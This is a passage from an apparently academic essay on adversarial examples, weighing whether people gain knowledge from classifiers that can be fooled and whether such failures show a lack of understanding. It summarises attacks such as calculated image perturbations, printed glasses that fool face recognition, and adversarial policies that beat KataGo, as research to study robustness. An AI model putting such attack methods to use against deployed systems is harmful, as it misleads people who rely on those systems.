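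shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of pictures the network labels by their shape and N_texture the number it labels by their texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard networks such as ResNet-50 favour texture on 70–80% of trials, which gives them a shape bias of 20–30%. Geirhos and colleagues found that the same network could learn to rely on shape when they trained it on stylised versions of the photographs.

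Some newer models score higher. Veerabadran and colleagues measured 41.7% for a modern convolutional network, which works up from small neighbouring areas, and 46.9% for a self-attention network, which can compare distant parts of the picture directly. They then asked 396 people which network's perturbation made a picture look more like the target. People reliably preferred the self-attention network's perturbations, which tended to follow the outlines in the original picture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks also come to rely on shape when their training is modelled on how human vision develops. Reznik and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers built from text-to-image generators have a human-like shape bias, but nobody has yet tested these classifiers on pictures like those in Reznik and colleagues' experiment.

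However, a higher shape bias is weak evidence that a network sees shapes as people do. The score ignores every picture that the network labels by neither cue. A network that labels ten pictures out of a hundred by shape, ten by texture and eighty by neither scores 50%, the same as one that labels fifty by each. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that the supposed texture often contains outlines of the object it came from, so a "texture" answer may be a response to shape. *Visual Anagrams* tested ordinary networks on pictures with the texture removed from the background. Their scores rose about as much as stylised training had raised scores on the standard pictures, although the networks had not changed.

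### An attack on one person's vision

In all these experiments, researchers designed the pictures against networks and then showed them to people. Someone who has a network's weights can calculate which small change will do the most damage. Gaziv and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for the human visual system.

Testing a system only with adversarial examples designed against another system can make it look much safer than it is. Nakkiran's perturbations nearly always fooled the network they targeted but hardly ever fooled a newly trained one, even though perturbations designed against the new network could fool it. Similarly, people who aren't fooled by perturbations designed against ordinary networks might still be fooled by ones designed against people.

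Veerabadran and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between people and a network that was also not the target, and found 52% for people and 85.3% for the network. But networks are probably more like one another than like a brain, which would make attacks transfer between them more easily. Nobody has yet shown that people share the networks' weakness, or tested people in a way that could rule it out.

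A true human equivalent of an adversarial example would start from a picture that a particular person recognises easily, for example as a panda. The attacker would search for a small change that made her see something else, perhaps a gibbon, however long she looked. There would also have to be some basis for calling her wrong, such as everyone else still seeing a panda.

Running such a search on a person would be slow. Reznik and colleagues' program could try up to 11,000 candidates in a single search, and it read the networks' exact probabilities for each one. At two seconds per picture, a person would need about six hours to view that many. They would give only a button press for each picture, and their response to the same picture would sometimes change between viewings.

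Two recent studies fitted a network to an individual and attacked the network instead of attacking the individual directly. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) worked with three macaques. They recorded from about ten sites in a late stage of a monkey's visual system, fitted a network to the recordings overnight, and used it to design nearly invisible changes to new pictures. The next day, one site that had responded to the unaltered pictures with 54 to 294 spikes a second averaged 514 for the altered ones. The researchers measured only neural activity, so we cannot tell from this result whether the monkeys took the pictures for something else.

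In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted networks to the answers of 18 people who had each classified about 500 handwritten digits. They then designed new digits that one member of a pair should read as, say, a 3 and the other as a 7. Compared with the first set, the new digits split pairs between the two intended readings about 3 percentage points more often. When a pair split this way, both people gave the answers intended for them about 12 percentage points more often. The method can evidently pick up differences between individuals, but the digits were ambiguous by design, so neither person was misreading a clear one.

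## Can a classifier that can be fooled still give knowledge?

People may still be able to gain knowledge by relying on a classifier, whether or not they share the networks' vulnerability to attack. It depends on what knowledge requires, and the case for classifiers is strongest under theories that require little more than a good success rate.

### Reliability without an explanation

According to reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, whether a belief is justified depends only on how often the process that produced it yields true beliefs, so the believer need not be able to explain how that process works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two birdwatchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so her belief is not justified. The expert's belief is justified because her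 skill is reliable, even though she cannot say exactly how she recognised the bird. By the same standard, someone can be justified in believing a reliable bird classifier even if nobody understands how it works.

But reliability depends on the surroundings. Smart and colleagues mention dragonflies, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck.

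Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted reliabilism to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They argue that a belief is justified if it results from running a reliable simulation. This view, computational reliabilism, is meant to explain how scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results when it runs through far too many steps for a person to check. They borrow a comparison from Goldman, in which a good cup of espresso today means there will probably be another tomorrow if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it came by luck from a bad one.

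Goldman did not require anyone to show that the process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek expect a researcher who vouches for a method to have reasons. They name four sources for these. Researchers can check that the program calculates correctly and that its results match the world, test whether the results hold up under different conditions, look at the program's past successes and failures, and consult experts.

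Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), he treats reliability as a propensity to give correct results across an appropriate range of cases, which a good track record does not guarantee. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused guidance software that had worked on every flight of Ariane 4. The software stored one measure of horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 flew differently and the number grew too large, so the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch.

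Attackers make a track record even less informative, because they can choose inputs unlike any the system has processed. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, acknowledge that all four sources are problematic under adversarial attack, and suggest that testing may have to continue for as long as the system is in use. They also argue that reliability is a property of the whole process that leads to a person's belief. If a rescue robot's screen reads "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may feel certain the door is there, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can then lead to a justified belief in one and an unjustified belief in the other.

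### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A classifier can have a high success rate without examining its inputs. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is right 98% of the time.

Even a reliabilist can deny that high accuracy is enough to justify a belief. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their ID photographs. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups. Durán maintains that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal because of his facial features, however well the network sorts the photographs. He also wants the method to meet scientific standards, which makes his theory more demanding than plain reliabilism. Plain reliabilism offers no obvious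 grounds for objecting to the network if it did equally well in use.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised another problem for reliabilists, which is that a few serious errors can undermine trust in a system that is almost always right. For example, a face-recognition program might place an innocent person at a crime scene. Adversarial examples can be such errors, since one absurd answer among thousands of good ones barely changes the success rate. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the grounds for calling the system reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Reliabilists can then revise their verdict on the system and keep their theory.

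Vandenburgh's objection applies even when the process is reliable and the answer is true. It rests on cases like Dharmottara's mirage, which philosophers call Gettier cases after Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper. In a well-known example from Bertrand Russell, a clock has stopped at 8:14, and someone happens to look at it when it really is 8:14. Her belief is true, and trusting clocks is normally reasonable, but she does not know the time.

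Vandenburgh compares this with a detector for Covid-19, using a case based on research by DeGrave and colleagues (2021). A hospital trains the detector on chest X-rays, taking those of uninfected patients from one public collection and those of infected patients from another. The collections also differ in ways unrelated to the disease, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, and the detector learns to use these differences. It does very well in tests because the test images come from the same two collections. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means that the network relies on a feature that accompanies the right label in its training data but has no causal connection with it. Even if the detector does well on the hospital's own patients, its correct answers depend partly on how those patients happened to be standing.

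The detector differs from the stopped clock because its method depends on luck, whereas the clock is a case of bad luck in the surroundings. Vandenburgh therefore finds a closer parallel in a puzzle about legal evidence. The Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in a city, and an unidentified bus has caused a crash. Anyone who always blames the largest company will be right more often than not, but the 80% figure has no direct connection with this crash. Most people would want a witness before holding the company liable. Vandenburgh concludes that we need knowledge before we can close an inquiry and act, and that an algorithm which supplies only statistical evidence does not deserve that much trust.

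The parallel is imperfect, because the detector does examine the patient's own X-ray, but the parallel holds to the extent that the detector would have given the same answer whatever the lungs looked like.

Similar arguments have appeared about language models. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares some of their correct answers to Gettier cases, because the answers are accurate but don't result from anything like skill. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards but fail internalist ones, which require access to the rational grounds for a belief. This counts against the chatbot having knowledge, but a person who relies on it may have grounds of her own, such as its record on similar questions.

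### Nearby situations and nearby pixels

The safety condition turns the complaint about luck into a test. Let w₀ be the actual situation, d(w₀, w) the distance from it to another possible situation w, and r the limit of what counts as nearby. A person's belief is safe if the following holds:

for every w with d(w₀, w) < r, if she forms the same belief in the same way in w, that belief is true in w.

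Distance here means roughly how much would have to be different. The belief based on the stopped clock is unsafe because the time could easily have been 8:15, and she would still have believed it was 8:14. The belief about the Blue Bus company is unsafe because another company's bus could easily have caused the crash.

When someone believes a classifier, the situations to check are the nearby ones in which it gives the same label. Vandenburgh argues that pixel distance, one of machine learning's exact measures of the distance between images, can be far too large or far too small to use for d.

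If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the situation would have been almost the same, but many pixel values in the X-ray would have changed. In an extreme case, moving a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the maximum amount. Conversely, someone could hack the hospital's records and replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's. The distance between the copy and the infected patient's X-ray is zero, but a great deal would have to be different for this replacement to happen.

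The altered panda image is very close to the original in pixel values. But before anyone could mistake the panda for a gibbon because of GoogLeNet's output, someone would have to calculate the pixel changes and replace the original file with the altered one. Where nobody is doing this, that situation is remote. An adversarial example within distance ε of an image therefore does not show that a belief based on the image is unsafe.

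Shortcuts are a more ordinary danger because they need no attacker. A healthy patient could easily have stood with the same amount of space above the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested this kind of case by combining healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' X-rays, and the detector did worse on the combined images. A network that recognises gulls by the water behind them may mistake a warbler in front of the same water for a gull.

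Using an irrelevant feature is not always unsafe, though. Vandenburgh imagines a program that must report whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. The program calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0. When x is 1, z is either 1 or 1.3, depending on y. A tool that highlights influential inputs could reasonably flag y, but the program is never wrong. Such tools can give grounds for suspicion, which the safety condition can then confirm or dismiss.

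### Likely errors and merely possible attacks

A good method can stop giving knowledge when the surroundings change. In Goldman's 1976 example, a driver passes through an area full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn. He is right, and for the right reason, but he could easily have been looking at a façade. Vandenburgh concludes, as many philosophers do, that the driver does not know he is looking at a barn.

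A Covid detector that also reacts to SARS, a related disease, can put doctors in the same position as the driver. Where SARS is very rare, the confusion hardly matters. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct Covid diagnosis is unsafe, because the patient could easily have been one with SARS.

Attackers can change the surroundings in the same way. Suppose that a classifier gives a certain label to 1,000 genuine inputs, and the label is right for 950 of them. Anyone who believes it is wrong 5% of the time. Now attackers add 200 forged inputs that also receive the label. The false share becomes

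(50 + 200) / (1,000 + 200) = 250 / 1,200,

or about 21%. The network and its answers to the genuine inputs are exactly as before, and so is its accuracy on the original test set. But someone who sees the label is now wrong about one time in five instead of one in twenty.

Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby when its probability, given the network's output, exceeds some threshold. In the example, the chance that a labelled input is a forgery is 200 in 1,200, or about 17%, so with a threshold of 10% the forgeries would make even the correct beliefs unsafe. But the result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If the attackers used ten techniques equally often, the chance of any one technique would be about 1.7%, and none would reach the threshold. The rule needs a principle for grouping errors, and it is not obvious what it should be.

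Vandenburgh denies that knowledge requires robustness to every possible attack. People gain knowledge from testimony even though a skilled liar could deceive them, and they recognise zebras at the zoo even though someone could have painted mules to look like them. Such deceptions do not threaten knowledge where they are unlikely. He applies the same reasoning to what Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) call "strange errors", mistakes by AI that seem bizarre to people. He argues that mistaking a façade for a barn would also seem strange to anyone who thought about what the two are made of. On his view, whether an error threatens knowledge depends on how likely people are to meet it, not on how strange it is.

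A hospital might therefore protect its doctors' knowledge by keeping outsiders away from its image files, without making the network any harder to fool. Vandenburgh accepts that this will not work everywhere. Anyone can post on social media, and people who want to hide from face recognition or run fake accounts have a strong incentive to develop better attacks. In such settings, knowledge may require a network that withstands such attacks.

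This fits Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, which Grote, Genin and Sullivan summarise in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. On this definition, something is robust only in relation to something else that may change. A network is robust if its performance stays fairly stable when its inputs change in ways people can reasonably expect where it is used. How much loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how serious mistakes would be. So the same network could be robust enough for a locked hospital archive but not for a social media site.

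It is hard to estimate how likely an attack is. Doctors' trust in a SARS detector does not make SARS more common, but people's trust in a system gives attackers a reason to target it. A lack of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that none will come, especially since successful forgeries may go unnoticed. A user's belief can be safe without her being able to tell that it is. Vandenburgh requires only that users be in a position to know, so they may meet his condition for trust without being able to check that they do.

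### Over what range should reliability hold?

Reliabilists face a related difficulty, because a success rate depends on which cases one counts. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, points out that almost every image classifier is unreliable over all possible inputs, most of which are visual static. Restricting the count to realistic pictures does not solve the problem. Alcorn and colleagues tested a network on vehicles turned in different directions, and it misclassified 97% of the possible poses, for example labelling an overturned school bus a snowplough.

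Buijsman thinks that people clearly can gain justified beliefs from such systems, so he proposes measuring reliability over a smaller range. This range includes only inputs that differ from the actual one in small and plausible ways, and only similar answers, so a network that recognises hammers well but printers badly can still justify a belief about a hammer. He gives the example of software that classified faces as male or female with about 99% accuracy for white men but only 65.3% for the group on which it did worst. On his account, this software can justify a belief about one person's face but not about another's.

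Buijsman includes adversarial cases in the range, but they affect his measure less than one might expect. For simplicity, he assumes that reliability is the share of cases in which the process gives a true belief. Random noise as faint as the panda's speckle almost never changes a network's answer, so if every possible change counted equally, a network that anyone with its weights could fool would score close to 100%. The same network would fail a safety condition that allowed no errors within a small pixel distance on nearly every image. Neither result is much help in deciding whether to trust the network. Buijsman's requirement that the changes be plausible helps, but how plausible a calculated perturbation is depends on whether anyone is likely to make one. That brings his account closer to Vandenburgh's than a simple measure of distance between inputs would.

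Buijsman also requires that a process not be reliable merely by accident. In David Henderson and Terence Horgan's variation on the barn example, a woman called Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now takes every yellow building for a barn. In her area, the yellow buildings happen to be real barns and the façades are other colours. Her beliefs about the yellow buildings there are always correct, but only by luck, so Buijsman denies that they are justified.

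Buijsman suggests that calibration, which here means training, makes a classifier's reliability non-accidental. But the X-ray detector learned its shortcut, the space above patients' shoulders, from its training data. It would therefore seem to pass this test on images from the same two collections. He leaves a fuller account of non-accidental reliability to future work. That account would have to identify which learned patterns are accidents of the data.

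### FaceNet and the patterned glasses

Jennifer Nagel is more optimistic about what training can achieve. Nagel (2023), in *Seeking Safety in Knowledge*, tries to explain safety by looking at face recognition, an ability that plainly gives people knowledge. She finds a model of it in FaceNet, a network that Google trained on 200 million photographs of 8 million people. FaceNet turns each photograph x into a list of 128 numbers, F(x), which is a point in what psychologists call face space. During training, it compares three photographs at a time: a and p show the same person, and n shows someone else. The training pushes the network towards

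‖F(a) − F(p)‖ < ‖F(a) − F(n)‖,

so that two pictures of one person end up closer together than pictures of different people, even if the lighting and angle differ. On a standard test in which the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, FaceNet was right 99.63% of the time, compared with 97.5% for people.

With enough training, FaceNet places photographs of each person in a separate region of face space. Nagel writes that it is "not hard to locate epistemic safety in FaceNet". If a photograph's point lies well inside Tom Hanks's region, FaceNet would still have identified him if the photograph had been slightly different. Near a blurred border between two people's regions, even a correct answer is unsafe, but that does not affect answers elsewhere.

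Nagel acknowledges that a network can go wrong by relying on accidental features of its training data. If every training picture of Robert Redford had the same two oddly coloured pixels, an overfitted network might recognise him by those pixels, and anyone could fool it by adding them to another face. She expects methods that prevent overfitting to make a network "impervious" to small, irrelevant changes. One such method is dropout, which she explains with a passage from the paper that introduced AlexNet. But Szegedy and colleagues later fooled AlexNet into answering "ostrich", so dropout had not protected it from such changes. In a note, Nagel adds that changes too small for people to see may be large for a network, and leaves adversarial examples outside the scope of her paper.

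They matter to her argument because a small change to a photograph need not be a small change in face space. Let m be the distance from F(x) to the edge of the person's region. FaceNet's answer is certain to survive a change d to the photograph if

‖F(x + d) − F(x)‖ < m.

Training with real photographs tends to increase m, but it does not directly limit how far the point can move when someone changes a photograph in a way that the training photographs don't vary. Suppose m is 0.5, random noise moves the point by 0.01, and a calculated perturbation of the same size moves it by 0.6. The point may then be well inside its region even though a small, calculated change to the photograph would cause the classifier to mislabel it.

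In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues showed that attackers could do something similar without touching the image file. They calculated colourful patterns for glasses frames, printed them and had people wear the frames in front of a camera. When one man wore the right pair, a network usually identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich. Other patterns kept the network from recognising the wearer at all. The networks they attacked had learned to tell faces apart by training on large collections of photographs, as FaceNet had, though FaceNet was not among them.

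Part of Nagel's account still holds. She observes that human face recognition would fail if people suddenly began wearing latex masks everywhere, but that this possibility does not make our judgements unsafe now, when such masks are rare. She could treat the glasses the same way. Where nobody wears them, someone who relies on the network to recognise a visitor can still have a safe belief.

The glasses weaken her claim about where safety is located. The arrangement of regions inside the network cannot guarantee safety, because the same network gives safe answers at a family party and unsafe ones at a door where impostors wear printed glasses. Safety depends on both the network and the people likely to stand in front of it. A guard at that door who knows the staff may do better to look for herself, because the man in the glasses does not look like Milla Jovovich to a person.

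### Safe beliefs and safe believers

The glasses that merely hide their wearer raise a problem for the safety condition. Suppose that the label in the earlier example was "wanted person", and that no forgeries were added, but 200 of the 950 people it correctly picked out put on such glasses and escape notice. The network now labels 800 people, of whom 50 are innocent, so the false share rises only from 5% to 6.25%. Beliefs based on the label are nearly as safe as before, yet the police miss 200 people they would have caught. The safety condition does not count these misses, because it applies only to situations in which someone holds the belief in question, and here the police fail to form it.

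Christian Piller argues in *Beware of Safety* that epistemologists have been concerned with the wrong thing. If B(p) means that someone believes p, the usual safety condition and its older rival, sensitivity, are

safety: B(p) → p
sensitivity: not-p → not-B(p).

The arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". The two lines would be equivalent if the arrow were the ordinary "if" of logic, but claims about what would happen do not reverse in this way. Safety means that the belief would be true if it were held, while sensitivity means that the belief would not be held if it were false.

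Piller thinks that only the second direction reflects an interest in truth. A person who wants comfortable shoes wants shoes that fit her feet, not feet that fit a particular pair of shoes. He imagines waking up on his wedding day to find that his watch shows ten to nine, when the ceremony starts at nine. He badly wants to know the time, so he shouts out of the window to a passer-by. But he does not want his belief that it is ten to nine to be true, either in the actual world or in nearby ones. He concludes that wanting safe beliefs is not wanting knowledge, and that safety has no place in epistemology.

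A defender of safety can reasonably reply that, although the bridegroom does not want it to be ten to nine, he may well want whichever belief he ends up with to be one that could not easily have been false. That wish does not favour any particular time, and it looks like an interest in truth.

Piller's positive proposal is more useful for judging classifiers. He argues that we want to be safe from error ourselves, meaning that we would not easily get the answer wrong, whatever the answer is. A police officer who relies on the network is less safe in this sense once 200 wanted people can walk past it undetected, even if the label is still usually right when it appears. Piller considers only possibilities close to the actual world, so his proposal does not require a classifier to withstand every conceivable attack. It does require users to consider how likely attackers are to hide true cases,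 as well as to forge false ones.

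## Does being fooled show that a network does not understand?

People can learn from a classifier that understands nothing, as they can from a dictionary. Many researchers have nonetheless treated adversarial examples as evidence about the network itself. Their reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Changes that have nothing to do with a category do not mislead anyone who understands it.
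2. Such changes mislead neural networks.
3. Therefore, neural networks do not understand the categories they apply.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested as much when they compared classifiers to a Potemkin village. They also gave 10,000 images of random static to a network trained on handwritten digits. For 98.35% of the images, it assigned some digit a probability above 50%, and its average confidence in those answers was 92.8%. They could train a network to stop doing this, but a single gradient step applied to the static fooled it again. They were more cautious in their closing remarks, where they wrote that labelling test data correctly "does not imply that our models truly understand" their tasks. This removes one reason to think that networks understand, whereas the argument above concludes that they do not.

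Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, draw the stronger conclusion from the panda picture, that the model has learned "spurious correlations" without understanding what it means to be a panda. They accept that training can make networks resist such attacks, but think that even a resistant network would not understand. In their view, understanding requires a subject who grasps what signs mean and experiences qualia, the felt qualities of perception, while a machine only processes signs according to rules. If they are right, a network that nobody could fool would understand no more than GoogLeNet does, so the panda picture adds little to their case. They also make the more modest claim that we can explain what such a machine does without mentioning understanding. One could say the same of a brain described neuron by neuron. They suspect that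 explaining human behaviour does require mentioning understanding, but leave that question open.

### What counts as being misled?

Taken strictly, the first premise would imply that people don't understand either, since illusions and hurried glances mislead them. A more plausible version is that someone who understands a category is hard to mislead when she has time to look. GoogLeNet still fails this test, but the test is now a matter of degree. A radiologist who misreads an X-ray at the end of a long shift still understands pneumonia. We call her mistake a slip because she would notice it on a second look, whereas GoogLeNet would label the altered panda a gibbon every time.

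The second premise assumes that the changes are irrelevant. They are irrelevant to the label a person would give, but Ilyas and colleagues showed that perturbations can contain patterns that help to classify new photographs. A network that responds to such a pattern is responding to evidence, though an attacker has forged it, and experts can fall for forgeries too. The panda case is odd because a faint pattern outweighed the face, the ears and the black patches, which had hardly changed. A zoologist could have discounted the pattern because she knows that it is at most a sign of a gibbon.

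The calculation that fools a network can also explain it. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for a computer to reach another decision. Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed such explanations, imagined a bank telling a customer that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. As Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out, the search for this explanation is the same optimisation problem as the search for an adversarial example:

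minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ ≠ y.

Here x is the original input, y is the network's answer to it, and d measures how far the new input x′ is from x. The new answer y′ is "loan approved" in one case and "gibbon" in the other.

Wachter and colleagues thought that adversarial examples fail as explanations because researchers measure distance in a way that favours tiny changes to many inputs, and because the altered images do not represent possible worlds. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a network, and that explains nothing either. Altered images can also fool networks after being printed and photographed, so they do represent possible worlds. Browne and Swift think the difference between adversarial examples and explanations lies in what the inputs mean. A bank's customer knows what income is and why the bank might care about it,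 but knowing the redness of one pixel does not help anyone understand why a network answered "building".

If researchers knew what a network's units stood for, the same calculation might produce useful explanations. For example, it might show that the network would have labelled a picture "car" if its unit for hubcaps had been more active. Some units respond to one recognisable kind of thing, such as sports balls, but another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

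In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2022), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben instead argues that an adversarial example must make the network give a wrong answer, but a counterfactual explanation need not. A counterfactual should also be as close to the original as possible, while an attacker can often accept a larger change. Suppose that raising one number in a loan application turns a refusal into an approval. This change explains the refusal whether or not the applicant could now repay the loan, but it fools the network only if she could not. Browne and Swift note that some decisions cannot be checked against an independent truth, because the bank's prediction itself determines who gets credit. It is then unclear what fooling the network would mean.

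The calculation shows what a network responds to, but saying that the network was misled requires a separate judgement about the right answer. The speckle added to the panda image correctly shows what would have made GoogLeNet answer "gibbon", even though people can't make sense of it.

### Answers that stay the same when they should change

Resisting perturbations does not show understanding either. A program that answers "panda" to every picture never changes its answer, and it plainly understands nothing. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found a less obvious form of this failure in working classifiers. They looked for pairs of images x and x* with

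D(x*) = D(x) but o(x*) ≠ o(x),

where D is the classifier's label and o is the label a person would give. In the panda's case the network's answer changed and the person's did not. Here it is the other way round.

To find such pairs, they built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and uses only a few of them, z_s, as the raw scores for the labels. The rest, z_n, play no part in the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse:

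x* = F⁻¹(z_s from the first image, z_n from the second).

The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 ImageNet labels. The researchers could pair practically any visible content with any set of scores. Yet the network classified ordinary ImageNet pictures competently, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for the standard network ResNet-18. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in ResNet-152, which cannot be run backwards.

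Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the picture that bears on it. In terms of information, written I,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The left side is all the information the image contains about its label y. The last term is the information the unused numbers could add once the scores are known. The images and their labels fix the left side, so when ordinary training increases the first term on the right, the last term shrinks by the same amount. But ordinary training need not reduce I(y; z_n), the information the unused numbers contain about the label by themselves. The researchers proposed training a second classifier to guess the label from the unused numbers, and penalising the network when that classifier succeeds.

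Adversarial training does not address this failure and could make it worse. If the permitted perturbation is large enough to change what a picture shows, as it was in some images Bartoldson and colleagues examined, training rewards the network for keeping a label that no longer applies.

### Potemkin understanding in language models

A language model can both define a concept and apply it, so researchers can compare the two. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins with how exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can therefore rule out all of these misunderstandings.

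Let an interpretation f assign 1 to each correct use of a concept and 0 to each incorrect one, and let f* be the right interpretation. A model has Potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in the keystone, but f ≠ f*.

An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when producing a new example and 40% of the time when editing one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27% of the time, reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that did not follow it, and then correctly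 answered that the words did not rhyme.

A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that no people took the same tests. This criticism is fair, because Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but do not measure how often people make them. The post also halves all three failure rates to undo the researchers' scaling, although they had scaled only the classification rate. Even with the halved rates, the post's author doubts that people would fail as often as the models.

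Another weakness of the formal definition is that a single wrong answer makes f differ from f*. People could meet that standard only if we disregarded their slips, and in that case we should disregard the models' slips too.

A test of consistency avoids some of these problems. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it to classify what it had written. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two models that reason step by step before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, scored 0.04 and 0.03. However, when models graded their own answers to related questions, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. These models are all now several generations old.

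Newer models can still miss a change in meaning. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would accept definitions with an essential part missing. One definition described a system whose interaction with its user resembles a human dialogue, and the false version left out the user. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. In one of these tests, Opus 4.6 supplied the missing part in its reasoning and then accepted the definition that lacked it.

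This resembles the failure that Jacobsen and colleagues described, since the answer stayed the same when the meaning changed. But a charitable human reader might also fill the gap without noticing, so this error is weak evidence that the model lacked the concept. It is better evidence that a model's written reasoning does not always determine its answer.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

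The board game Go is a useful test of whether such failures disappear once a system is good enough at its task, because programs play it far better than people do. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its developers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move.

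Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and it could make only legal moves. The first version tricked KataGo into passing too early, but a simple rule about passing prevented this. The second led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

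The attacker plays Go so poorly that human amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its practice games. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a retrained version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

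Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to fix the problem. They tested later versions of KataGo and put one network through nine rounds of attack and defence. They also trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, in case KataGo's convolutional network was at fault. New attackers beat all of these programs. The table combines the two teams' results with a figure from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the second study by the research organisation FAR.AI:

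| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after retraining | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
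| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks used rings. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round network at 512 visits and 4% at 4,096. But no defence removed the weakness, and training the final attacker in the nine-round experiment took only 26% as much computation as training the network it attacked.

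These results are stronger evidence of a missing concept than the panda is, because people can see exactly what KataGo gets wrong. Tseng and colleagues say that a person can easily explain to a novice how to defend a ring, and that the differences between rings hardly matter to people. KataGo trained on many rings and still mishandled new ones. Its developer suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on larger groups. He thought the convolutional design might be responsible, but the vision transformer's losses count against that part of his explanation.

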